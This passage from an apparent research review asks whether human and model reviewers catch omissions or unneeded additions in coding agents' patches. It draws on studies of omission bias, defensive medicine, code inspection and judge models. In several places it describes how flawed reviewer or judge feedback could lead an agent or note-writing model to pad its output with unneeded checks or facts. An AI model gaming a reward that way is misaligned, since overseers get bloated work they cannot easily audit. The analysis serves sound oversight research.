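*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the average could be slight or fairly large. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. Some tests suggested that journals had favored positive results, but the effect remained after most of the corrections for this.

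The vaccine studies remain the most disputed part of this literature. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the studies show omission bias at all. Critics argue that asking people for the highest death rate they would tolerate requires a complicated calculation, and that asking them to choose between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be more accurate. In Connolly and Reb's own data, people leaned toward vaccination.

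People also seem to expect this leniency and use it. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) proposes that people choose harmful omissions because others condemn them less. The evidence includes a game in which one player could get a selfish division of money by letting a default stand, even though a better option was available. According to *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior*, players let the selfish default stand more often when a third person could punish them. The threat of a penalty moved players toward the behavior an observer would penalize less, which resembles the mechanism proposed for AI agents but in the opposite direction.

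### When doing nothing brings more blame

The characters in these stories have no special obligation to their victims. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied this obligation by making the two people friends or strangers, or by making one the other's superior. Participants still judged an active lie as worse than deliberately withholding the truth, but this omission bias was weaker in roles with more responsibility. They also judged people in those roles more by the outcome. The meta-analysis by Yeung and colleagues also found some sign that responsibility matters, but its statistical models gave conflicting results, and the sample of studies was small.

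A person's role also affects how much others blame them. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, told 209 people about a manager and a technician whose company installs a cheaper part that raises its emissions. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician even when the technician had made the decision.

A bad earlier result can turn the judgment around. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, described two Dutch football coaches whose teams had each lost 4–0. For the next match, coach Steenland fields three new players and coach Straathof keeps the same team, and both teams lose 3–0. Participants said which coach would feel more regret. Other participants read that the teams had won their previous match, or read nothing about it. Pooled across three experiments,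 the answers were:

| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Ratings of responsibility followed a similar pattern. After an earlier defeat, participants rated the passive coach's responsibility for the new defeat at 5.2 on a seven-point scale and the active coach's at 3.2. With no earlier result, they rated both coaches at 4.0.

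The defeat also had to be evidence that the team needed changing. In a further experiment, amateur teams had lost their previous match either to another amateur team or to a professional one. After a defeat by amateurs, 38 of 50 participants assigned more regret to the coach who changed nothing. Only 27 of 50 did so after a defeat by professionals, which is little evidence that an amateur team needs changing. That is close to the 25 expected by chance.

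A shared expectation of action can have the same effect. Feldman and Albarracín (2016) found that people regret actions more than inactions when the social norm favors inaction, and that a norm of action greatly weakens or reverses this difference. Penalty kicks in football are a well-known example from outside the laboratory. Goalkeepers must choose a move before they can clearly see where the ball is going. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) analyzed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships and concluded that the best strategy was to stay in the center of the goal. The keepers dived 94% of the time (Thompson 2008, *Goalkeeper Science*). Those who stayed put stopped 33.3% of kicks, compared with 14.2% for dives to the left and 12.6% for dives to the right (*The art of the save for goalie and investor*, republished by Americans for Ben-Gurion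 University).

Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute the diving to a norm. Because everyone expects a keeper to dive, a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still. In their survey of goalkeepers, 15 said their position would affect how bad they felt about a goal, and 11 of those 15 said they would feel worse if they had stayed in the center, *The Psychologist* reported.

The evidence that diving is a mistake is weaker than the evidence for the norm. Keepers dived 94% of the time, so they stayed put for fewer than 20 of the 286 kicks, and the 33.3% save rate for staying put is based on only a few saves. Kickers would also adjust if keepers began to stand still. *Should I stay or should I go* reanalyzed the same kicks, added 1,043 from the German Bundesliga, and rejected the conclusion that keepers have an action bias, a preference for acting even when doing nothing would work better. These objections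 don't affect the survey, though 15 keepers is a small sample.

### A reviewer and an agent

Whether these findings apply to a reviewer of an agent's work depends first on what counts as an omission. In the psychological studies, an omission usually leaves things as they would have been without the person, and Spranca and colleagues found that people excuse omissions partly because the harm would have happened anyway. That excuse does not cover an agent that writes a new function and forgets to check for a blank phone number, because without the agent there would be no function to crash. A reviewer could reasonably see handing in the broken function as an action rather than an omission. Omission bias fits better when an agent comes across a bug in existing code and leaves it there.

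The agent also has an assigned task, and its user may have asked for thorough work. This gives it something like a responsible role, so a reviewer should pay more attention to the outcome and less to whether the agent acted. But Haidt and Baron found that even people in responsible roles got more blame for acts than for omissions, so their results give no reason to expect that difference to disappear or reverse.

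A bug report is a closer match to the lost football game. Something has already gone wrong, and an agent that returns the code unchanged is in Straathof's position. If the bug recurs, a reviewer will probably hold the agent more responsible than if it had tried a fix that failed. When the agent reviews a pull request that nobody has complained about, there is no earlier failure, so the usual bias against acting should apply. Some failures resemble a loss to professionals. If a test run failed because the network was down, the agent has no reason to change the code, and a reviewer who knows the cause should not expect a change.

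Norms are harder to assign to a coding agent because different kinds of norm can conflict. Feldman, in *What is normal*, separates what a person usually does, what others expect, and what the group approves of. An agent's reviewers may be used to long patches full of checks, while the project's written guidelines call for the smallest change that works. Extra checks might irritate a developer who has worked under those guidelines for years more than someone who mainly wants the agent to finish.

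The football and goalkeeper studies also measured regret, which is a poor measure of blame. In Jamison and colleagues' replication, people blamed the harmful action more but thought the passive character would feel more regret. The coaches' responsibility ratings are better evidence of how a reviewer would judge, but they come from an experiment with 75 students. Participants in all of these studies judged people in short stories, and the moral studies mostly involved characters who knew that their choice would hurt someone. A reviewer who finds a missing null check is unlikely to suspect malice, so omission bias may be weaker in code review than the reported effect of 0.45 standard deviations.

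### Tests that cannot change the decision

People often want more information even when it is useless to them. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave participants problems about fictitious diseases. In a problem of this type, a patient has an 80% chance of having disease A and a 10% chance each of having B or C. Each disease needs its own treatment. A test is always positive for B and negative for C, but for A the two results are equally likely.

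Out of 100 such patients, 50 will test positive, of whom 40 have A and 10 have B. The other 50 will test negative, of whom 40 have A and 10 have C. The chance of A is therefore 80% after either result, so the doctor should treat the patient for A without testing. Many participants wanted the test anyway. They seem to have valued it because it could distinguish B from C, without considering whether the result would change the treatment.

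The same wish may explain Ritov and Baron's risk-group result. Parents became more reluctant to vaccinate when they knew that a relevant fact existed but that they could not learn it, even though their child's odds were unchanged.

A reviewer with this habit could ask an agent for an additional test or log message whose result would not change whether the patch is accepted. The request would feel like diligence, and the agent would learn that leaving out such things is penalized. In the threshold formula, these requests are false alarms, and even a few of them can make useless additions worthwhile for the agent. But participants in the disease problems were choosing a test for a patient, not grading a doctor who had skipped one, so it is an assumption that people who want useless information would also penalize its absence.

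### Overlooking what could go

Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes*, found a related habit: people trying to improve something often overlook the option of removing part of it. In one experiment, participants received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They had to make it stable enough to hold a brick above a small figure, and they earned a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the single block so that the roof sat on the layer below, which cost nothing. Only 41% of participants did this, compared with 61% when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free.

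The reminder gave participants no new information, because under the original instructions they paid only for added pieces. This suggests that many of them had not thought of removing pieces, rather than considering it and rejecting it. In other experiments, participants missed subtractive solutions more often when they were also doing a second task. The researchers also looked at suggestions people had sent to a new university president, and only about 11% involved getting rid of something.

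A reviewer who asks "how could this patch be better?" faces the same kind of problem. If people think of additions first, reviewers will ask for more tests and more error handling, and an unneeded check will survive because nobody considered deleting it. Reviewers would then catch fewer unneeded additions, even if they had no opinion about how serious those additions are. This should be easy to correct, since a one-line reminder made a large difference in the Lego task. The comparison is limited, though, because developers have more practice at deleting code than most people have at dismantling Lego structures, and a reviewer often has a good reason to ask for an addition.

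### Noticing what is not there

Other findings suggest that reviewers will miss omissions. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980), in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*, had people work out how one set of symbols differed from another. Participants found the rule much more easily when the right answer was the one with a distinctive symbol than when it was the one without it, even though both versions held the same information. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and researchers had earlier found it in pigeons.

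Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested a situation closer to review. They gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as battery and fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each branch was to blame. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to the last branch. Other people saw a diagram with three branches removed, including the ignition and starting systems. If they had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems" and assigned it about 47% of failures, but they assigned it only 14%.

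Consumer researchers use the term omission neglect for a similar insensitivity to missing information, as in Kardes, Pfeiffer and Bechkoff's chapter *Omission Neglect in Consumer Judgment and Choice* (2012). A shopper may form a confident opinion of a camera from a description that leaves out its battery life. Judge models also have trouble noticing missing information, as Fox and colleagues' experiment with clinical notes showed.

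Thinking of something to add is different from noticing what is missing, so these findings need not contradict the Lego experiment, where people thought of additions too readily. A reviewer of the short phone number function can easily suggest a log message or a check on the number's length. To notice the blank phone field, they have to know or find out that customers may leave it empty, and nothing in the function shows this. The same reviewer could therefore raise several false alarms about missing features and overlook the real omission.

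An unneeded check is visible, but the reviewer may not recognize it as unneeded. In the phone number example, the check looks like good practice until the reviewer opens the calling code and learns that the customer always exists.

### Defensive medicine

For decades, doctors have faced more blame for omitting needed care than for providing unneeded care, and economists have measured how they respond. If a doctor doesn't order a scan and the patient turns out to have a tumor, the patient is harmed and may sue. An unnecessary scan usually leads to a bill and some inconvenience. Defensive medicine means providing or avoiding care mainly to reduce legal risk.

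Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where lawsuits are common, and 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used clinically unnecessary imaging, such as a CT scan. Doctors also reduced the care they offered, with 42% restricting their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures. The 93% figure is probably higher than a disinterested observer would find, because malpractice insurance in the state was expensive and hard to get at the time, and the respondents had an interest in limits on lawsuits.

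Doctors' statements that they practice defensively also reveal little about how much of their care is defensive. In *The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services*, Rothberg, Class and colleagues (2014) asked 36 hospital doctors to rate how defensive their own orders for 769 patients were. The doctors rated 28% of the orders as at least partly defensive. Weighted by how defensive each order was, these made up 13% of the costs, but purely defensive orders made up only 2.9%. Most defensive care apparently had some medical purpose too. Agents' code presents a similar difficulty, because a single check can be partly useful and partly a precaution against criticism.

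Doctors who provide more care seem to face fewer malpractice claims. Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Spending and Subsequent Risk of Malpractice Claims*, followed about 24,600 Florida doctors through more than 18 million hospital admissions. They grouped the doctors in each specialty by how much their patients' care cost in one year, then counted the malpractice claims that arose from incidents in the next year. Among internists, the yearly chance of an incident that led to a claim fell from 1.5% in the lowest-spending fifth to 0.3% in the highest-spending fifth. Among obstetricians, it fell from 5.7% for those who performed the fewest cesarean sections to 2.7% for those who performed the most.

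If the extra spending caused the drop in claims, then doctors who spend defensively are responding correctly to the penalties they face. The study cannot establish this because it had no good measure of how ill the patients were and no way to distinguish defensive spending from better care. Doctors who order more tests might miss fewer diseases, in which case the lower claim rate would reflect less harm. The same ambiguity would arise if an agent's longer patches drew fewer complaints.

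How much of the extra care is waste is disputed. In *National Costs of the Medical Liability System*, Mello, Chandra and colleagues (2010) estimated that defensive medicine cost the United States about $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars. This was most of the $55.6 billion they attributed to the liability system, a total equal to 2.4% of health spending. They regarded the evidence for the defensive medicine figure as much weaker than the evidence on payments to patients.

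More direct evidence comes from places where the threat of lawsuits changed. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared American states that limited malpractice liability with states that did not. Among elderly patients with serious heart disease, the limits cut hospital spending by 5 to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that barred active-duty soldiers, but not their family members, from suing over treatment at military hospitals. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on inpatient care by about 5%, and patients did no worse on measured outcomes. In both studies, the extra care that doctors provided under the threat of lawsuits seems to have done little good.

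In *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) found that after Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue emergency doctors, the doctors ordered about as many scans and admitted about as many patients as before. They may never have ordered many scans for legal reasons. Or they may have done so, and continued because the extra scans had become part of what emergency doctors consider normal care, or because patients and hospitals still expected them.

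The share is only around 5%, even though 93% of doctors reported defensive practice. The spending studies are the better guide to the size of the effect because they compare what doctors did under different penalties. They are also the closest human parallel to changing an agent's reward and counting its additions. The parallel is imperfect because doctors are paid for many of the extra tests and bear almost none of their cost, so fear of lawsuits is only one of several pressures toward more care.

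### Expected effects on detection and charge

Reviewers who judge a patch only by reading it should have a low detection rate for omissions, because nothing in the patch shows that a check is missing. A checklist of the inputs that the code must handle should raise the rate, since reviewers can check the patch against each item. The detection rate for unneeded additions is harder to predict. The extra code is visible, but people rarely think of removing things unless prompted. Asking reviewers to look for lines that could be removed should therefore raise the detection rate for additions much more than asking them to review carefully.

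A reviewer's penalty for a fault they have noticed depends primarily on how much harm it does. When a missing check and an unnecessary one do equal harm, omission bias predicts a somewhat larger penalty for the unnecessary one. This difference should shrink, and could reverse, if the agent was supposed to resolve a bug report.

Medical cases also suggest that the faults reviewers detect depend on how they learn of them. A patient with a missed tumor eventually learns of it through the illness, without having to notice what is absent from the medical record. Similarly, when a program crashes on a blank phone number, the error message points to the line that needed a check, but a check that never fires produces no message. Reviewers who learn about faults from failures in use should therefore detect many more omissions than additions, even if they would have missed those omissions when reading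 the patch. If so, demands for unneeded checks should be most common in teams that have recently had an outage caused by a missing check.

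## What human code reviewers object to

### Missing, wrong and extra

By 1976, programmers at IBM were sorting the errors they found in each other's work into missing, wrong and extra. Fagan describes the procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. About four people meet to review a design or a piece of code. One explains it step by step, following every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. A moderator writes down each error, its type, and whether it is major or minor.

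The inspectors prepare with a checklist. Fagan's sample checklist for design logic has 14 questions about missing things, four about wrong things and one about extra things. Some of the 14 are about the sort of check that a cautious agent adds, such as a test for every unique value of the inputs. The question about extra things is whether every block in the design is necessary.

The list may simply reflect what went wrong most often. Fagan advises teams to study which types of error recent inspections found, so that they can concentrate on the most productive areas. That is sensible, but it could preserve a blind spot, because a team that looks mostly for omissions will tend to find them and then use those results to guide its next inspection.

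Fagan also argues for looking hard for errors early, because fixing them late in development can take 10 to 100 times as much work. This probably applies more to missing checks than to unneeded ones, which are usually about as easy to delete next year as today.

The insurance company Aetna tried inspections on a 4,439-statement program in 1975 and found 38 errors per thousand statements. About half were errors of logic, and most of those involved something missing rather than an incorrect design. Testing later found another eight errors per thousand statements, and six months of use revealed no more, so Fagan calculated that the inspections had caught 82% of the errors.

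That calculation leaves out unneeded code that works. Fagan counts something as an error if it causes a malfunction or keeps the program from meeting its specification, and an unneeded check normally does neither. If the inspectors passed over it, no test was likely to fail and no user was likely to complain later, so it would never enter the error total against which Fagan measured their success.

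Under IBM's later Orthogonal Defect Classification, developers likewise mark each defect as missing, incorrect or extraneous. These records include only the defects that reviewers wrote down, so calculating detection rates would also require knowing how many defects of each kind the code contained.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by using programs whose faults are already known. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 74 people, 32 of them professional programmers, look for faults in small programs. The four programs in the study contained 34 known faults. The participants used three methods:

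- Code readers worked out what each part of a program did and compared the result with the specification.
- Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked the output.
- Structural testers read the source code and chose inputs until they had executed every statement.

The professionals found the most faults by reading code and the fewest by structural testing.

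Basili and Selby also divided the faults into omissions and commissions. They used "commission" for existing code that is incorrect, such as a calculation with the wrong arithmetic operator, so neither category covers working code that nobody needs.

Their three methods help explain why omissions and additions have to be looked for in different ways. A structural tester can execute every statement of the short phone number function without trying a blank number, because a missing check has no statement to execute. A code reader or functional tester would find the omission if the specification said that the phone field was optional. But it wouldn't help them find the unnecessary check for a missing customer, since the function returns the right result with or without it. To find that, someone has to ask whether each line is needed, as the last question on Fagan's list does.

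### Objections to code that works

Code review has become less formal since Fagan's time. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes a flexible process in which reviewers read small changes on their own schedule and comment through an online tool.

Much of what reviewers raise has little to do with whether the code works. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes two studies of this. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that most defects identified in reviews by professionals and students affected how easily people could understand and change the code, rather than what it visibly did. Beller and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in the changes developers made in response to reviews in two open-source projects.

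These categories do not separate requests to add from requests to remove. A reviewer who asks for an explanatory comment and one who asks the author to delete an unused function both want code that is easier to change. A reviewer concerned with what the code does could ask for a missing null check or for the removal of a check that hides an error. Still, both studies show that people often object to code that works, so a human reviewer can penalize an unneeded check that a test suite would not catch.

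In one of their two projects, Beller and colleagues also found that tasks involving more files and more code led to more changes after review. An agent that adds unneeded code to its patches may therefore get more comments, although bigger tasks also give an author more chances to make real mistakes.

### Comments on agents' pull requests

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) collected 19,450 comments that reviewers left on specific lines in 3,177 pull requests by coding agents. A language model assigned each comment to one of 12 themes. It chose the same theme as a human annotator for 79% of a sample of 571 comments.

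The table shows each theme's share of the 19,007 comments that received a valid label. The last column is a rough guess, based on each theme's keywords, at whether reviewers wanted the agent to add or remove something.

| Theme | Share of comments | Probable request |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality and logic | 38.5% | either |
| Restructuring, simplification and redundancy | 14% | mostly remove or rewrite |
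| Documentation | 11.4% | mostly add or correct |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% | neither |
| Reverts and rollbacks | 10% | mostly remove |
| Tests | about 5% | mostly add |
| Dependencies, security, build settings and the rest | about 10% | either |

If the guesses were right for every comment, requests to remove would make up 24% of the total and requests to add about 17%. But the comments on functionality could easily reverse that order, because they would include both complaints about a forgotten case and objections to an unwanted option.

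The revert theme is also ambiguous because its keywords include "restore" as well as "revert", and a reviewer who asks an agent to restore a deleted function is complaining that something is missing. The counts still make it unlikely that reviewers complain only about omissions. Haider and Zimmermann recommend that developers of agents reduce changes that do not serve the purpose of the pull request.

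Haider and Zimmermann also compared accepted and rejected pull requests, which hints at how heavily reviewers penalize each kind of fault. Documentation accounted for 13.0% of comments on accepted pull requests and 10.1% on rejected ones, while tests accounted for 5.4% and 6.5%. Reverts were somewhat more common on rejected pull requests, but that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps reviewers ask for missing documentation mainly when they already intend to accept the code, in which case the omission leads to a revision rather than a rejection. However, the differences are small, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

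Many of these reviewers may have been AI agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from the same public dataset and found that AI agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments on agents' work. Haider and Zimmermann do not mention removing comments by automated reviewers, so their themes probably mix human and machine objections.

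Most agents' pull requests had no recorded review at all. Among 33,596 of them in popular repositories, Duma and colleagues found the following:

| Recorded review | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% |
| With at least one person taking part | 15.9% |

A maintainer (someone responsible for a project's code) can inspect a change and merge it without commenting, so some of the pull requests in the top row did have a human reader. People do not seem to neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories where the dataset included pull requests from both agents and human developers, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the developers'.

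The human comments did differ in form. In popular repositories, 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix or rerun something. About 65% were review comments, a category that includes remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

If developers count a patch merged without comment as approved when they train an agent, the agent gets no penalty for omissions or unneeded additions in the patch.

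Farrag's study offers some evidence on how far reviewers look beyond the patch. It covers 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, excluding comments from accounts marked as bots. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code, a file or a directory that the pull request had not touched. Chance matches would account for only a little over one percentage point of that. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", referring to a function that already existed in another file. A reviewer who writes this may be asking the agent both to delete its own code and to call the existing function, so the comment does not fit neatly under either "add" or "remove".

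Reviewers often have to look beyond the patch to recognize an unneeded check, as with the phone number function. The 6.5% share suggests that they rarely cite evidence from outside the patch. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses about four in ten such references on agents' pull requests. Reviewers can also read the calling code without mentioning it.

### Passing the tests but not the review

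*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was given 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one solution for each of 15 tasks and looked for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was ready to merge, not even the four that passed the tests.

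| Fault | Among the 4 that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or typing problems | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |
| Core function missing or incorrect | 1 | 11 |

Reviewers complained more often about omissions than additions. Fourteen of the 15 solutions lacked adequate tests, and 11 of the 13 that needed documentation had too little or got it wrong. Nine had other quality problems, only some of which involved excess code. METR's choice of categories may account for part of this difference because, like Fagan's checklist, it includes missing work but has no separate entry for unneeded work. Both software projects also hold contributors to very high standards of testing and documentation.

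METR estimated that the four solutions that passed the tests would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task, so the faults the tests missed were far from trivial.

Two of the solutions show how much test results and human judgments differ on the two kinds of fault. One task called for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji or a combined character. The agent's version passed all the tests, but it contained three type checks that the developer's version lacked and that METR considered redundant. It also did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work.

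In the other task, the developer's code first looked for custom rules that users had registered. The agent's much shorter solution left out that step and failed two tests. So the tests caught the omission but not the additions. METR's staff noticed both, but unlike ordinary reviewers, they could compare each solution with the developer's.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study, in which four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by agents. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each pull request. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human work.

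The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal: the patch failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Poor quality included verbose code and departures from the project's standards. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so the most common fault in the 2025 study could not count against an agent here. It also removed leftover debugging files before the review, so the maintainers could not penalize agents for that clutter.

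GPT-5's patches had substantially more quality problems than the Claude models' patches. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, changed far more code than necessary in the repair experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Excess code may also have contributed to reviewers rejecting GPT-5's patches, but METR's data cannot confirm this because the published categories do not separate verbosity from other quality problems.

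The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so they must have rejected at least one patch in six despite considering it nearly finished. Rejection is therefore an imprecise measure of how serious a fault is, because a maintainer can reject a patch over something that takes a few minutes to fix. Human developers normally get the chance to make that fix, but the agents in this study had only one attempt.

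### Choosing between two working repairs

Zhu and colleagues directly compared people's reactions to smaller and larger edits. Three annotators, each with five to ten years of experience in software development, judged the same 100 pairs of repairs. The repairs in each pair fixed the same damaged function and passed all its tests. For each pair, the annotators chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that preserved the original code more faithfully. They did not know which model had written each repair or how the researchers had scored it.

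A majority of the three annotators found the smaller edit easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful in 96.9%, excluding pairs where the majority saw a tie or there was no majority. All three gave the same answer about ease of review in 77 of the 100 pairs.

Experienced developers therefore recognize excess code when they see a leaner version next to it, and they find the excess code harder to review. An ordinary reviewer sees only one patch and has to imagine the leaner version. They may not think to do that, just as many participants in the Lego experiment did not think of removing a block.

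Zhu and colleagues also scored how much complexity each repair added to the code, based on features such as extra branches and nesting, so a spare `if` raises the score. Among decided pairs whose scores differed, the majority of annotators found the repair that added less complexity easier to review 72.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotators seem to have responded more to the amount of changed code than to added branches, so a single spare check might bother a reviewer very little.

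The result for faithfulness is unsurprising, since a repair that changes less will usually preserve more. Ease of review is a better sign of what people dislike, but a developer could find a patch tedious to read and still want to merge it for its extra checks. The annotators were also acquaintances of the researchers, though from outside their group. Every repair passed its tests, so no annotator had to choose between a long version that handles a blank phone number and a short one that crashes.

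### Detection and charge

None of these studies gave human reviewers omissions and unneeded additions at equal rates. Basili and Selby knew which omissions their programs contained but compared those omissions with incorrect code. Zhu and colleagues compared different amounts of unneeded code without including any omissions. Davila and Nunes found that experiments with human participants are also scarce in research on code review tools, which researchers mostly evaluate offline.

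People's detection rates for the two kinds of fault are therefore unknown. The evidence suggests that they depend heavily on the materials the reviewer has. A checklist like Fagan's directs attention to omissions, and a leaner version of the same patch makes unneeded code easy to see. Reviewers of agents' pull requests rarely have a leaner version, so they probably miss many unneeded checks. They may also miss many omissions unless a specification or test draws attention to the missing case.

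Better evidence shows that reviewers penalize unneeded code. Developers find bulky repairs harder to review, and maintainers reject some working patches because of their quality. Nobody has measured whether they penalize an equally harmful omission more. The answer may depend on the omission, because a missing paragraph of documentation and a missing null check have very different consequences. Reviewers do seem to mind excess code when they see it, so if human feedback teaches agents to add unneeded checks, a likely reason is that reviewers often don't notice them.

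## What model reviewers miss and what they wrongly report

AI agents already write most of the review comments on other agents' pull requests, so the habits of model reviewers may matter more than those of human reviewers. Studies of these habits seem to conflict. When researchers plant faults in a text, judge models detect wrong additions much more often than omissions, so their feedback would teach an agent to leave things out. But when researchers show judge models correct code, the models often report faults in it, including missing features that nobody requested, which would teach an agent to add things.

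### Lines missing from a document

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice omissions under easy conditions. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, gave a model both versions, and asked it to list the missing lines, which an ordinary file-comparison program can do perfectly. They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 100% only if the model lists every missing line and nothing else.

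Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of 14 models on pull requests, at 40.0%, compared with its 96.0% on number sequences and 72.7% on poems. Models tended to do worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for a reviewer looking for a single missing check.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset at the same rate and asked three models to find them. All three scored at least 86.2% on pull requests and about 99.5% on poems. But a line about Harry Potter is easier to spot in a code change than an unneeded null check, so these scores probably overstate how well models would find plausible additions.

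Fu and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When they put a visible marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although the markers also turn the task into a search for something present. A reviewer can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

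### A fact missing from a clinical note

Code reviewers don't have a complete version of the patch to compare against. The clinical notes experiment by Fox and colleagues is closer to their situation, since the judge sees a transcript of the consultation and has to work out what the note should contain. Even with the transcript, the judges were far better at spotting false content than missing facts, and some did no better than chance on missing facts.

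The eight judge setups were all the combinations of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also checked for important omissions, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times, with the answers averaged. The best setup ranked the note with the omission below its clean version 63% of the time, counting ties as half. In practice there is no clean version to compare against, and on single notes this setup flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones.

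Two of the setups gave similar results with a Gemini model as the judge. On a smaller set of notes, more reasoning raised one judge's result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but the results on false content also rose, so the gap between the two did not close.

Human reviewers may not have this gap. Fox and colleagues did not test any, but they cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted factual errors. The texts and the task differed from those in Fox and colleagues' study, so the evidence is only suggestive.

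The planted additions and alterations in the notes were false, so a judge could catch them by comparing the note with the transcript. An unneeded check in a patch usually doesn't contradict the task description, so the high detection rates for false content don't show that a judge model would recognize unneeded code.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues argue that a judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to look up. They instead have a model list the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then check the note for each fact separately. On pairs set aside for testing, this raised the result on omissions to 0.79, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 across three runs of the best ordinary judge. Giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each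 fact.

The table shows how often different methods flagged single notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate checks; flag if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Separate checks; flag if a critical or supporting fact is missing | 59.0% | 35.7% |
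| Simple fact list; flag if any fact is not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The last two rows show how trying to catch more omissions can encourage padding. Good notes leave out minor facts, so a judge that checks for every fact will flag omissions in almost every note. If those flags lowered a training reward, the model writing the notes would earn more reward by including everything.

The two more useful methods, in the second and third rows, still miss most omissions. In 57 of the 293 notes with an omission, the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The separate checks caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. Neither method's threshold worked well on real notes from commercial products, where the methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that an earlier audit had cleared. Some of those notes may have had omissions that the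 audit missed.

Checking facts one by one also made the judge worse at detecting false content. It scored 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge. An invented fact doesn't remove a real one, so the note still passes every check. A code reviewer using a list of required behaviors would have the same problem detecting an unneeded check in the code. The list would also have to be complete. In the phone number example, the reviewer would catch the omission only if whoever wrote the list knew that customers could leave the field blank.

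### Additions to complete lists

Chen and colleagues removed the need for outside knowledge. They showed GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed answer key. The model could suggest words to remove from the key or add to it. Some keys were correct, some contained two words that broke the rule, and some lacked two words that belonged.

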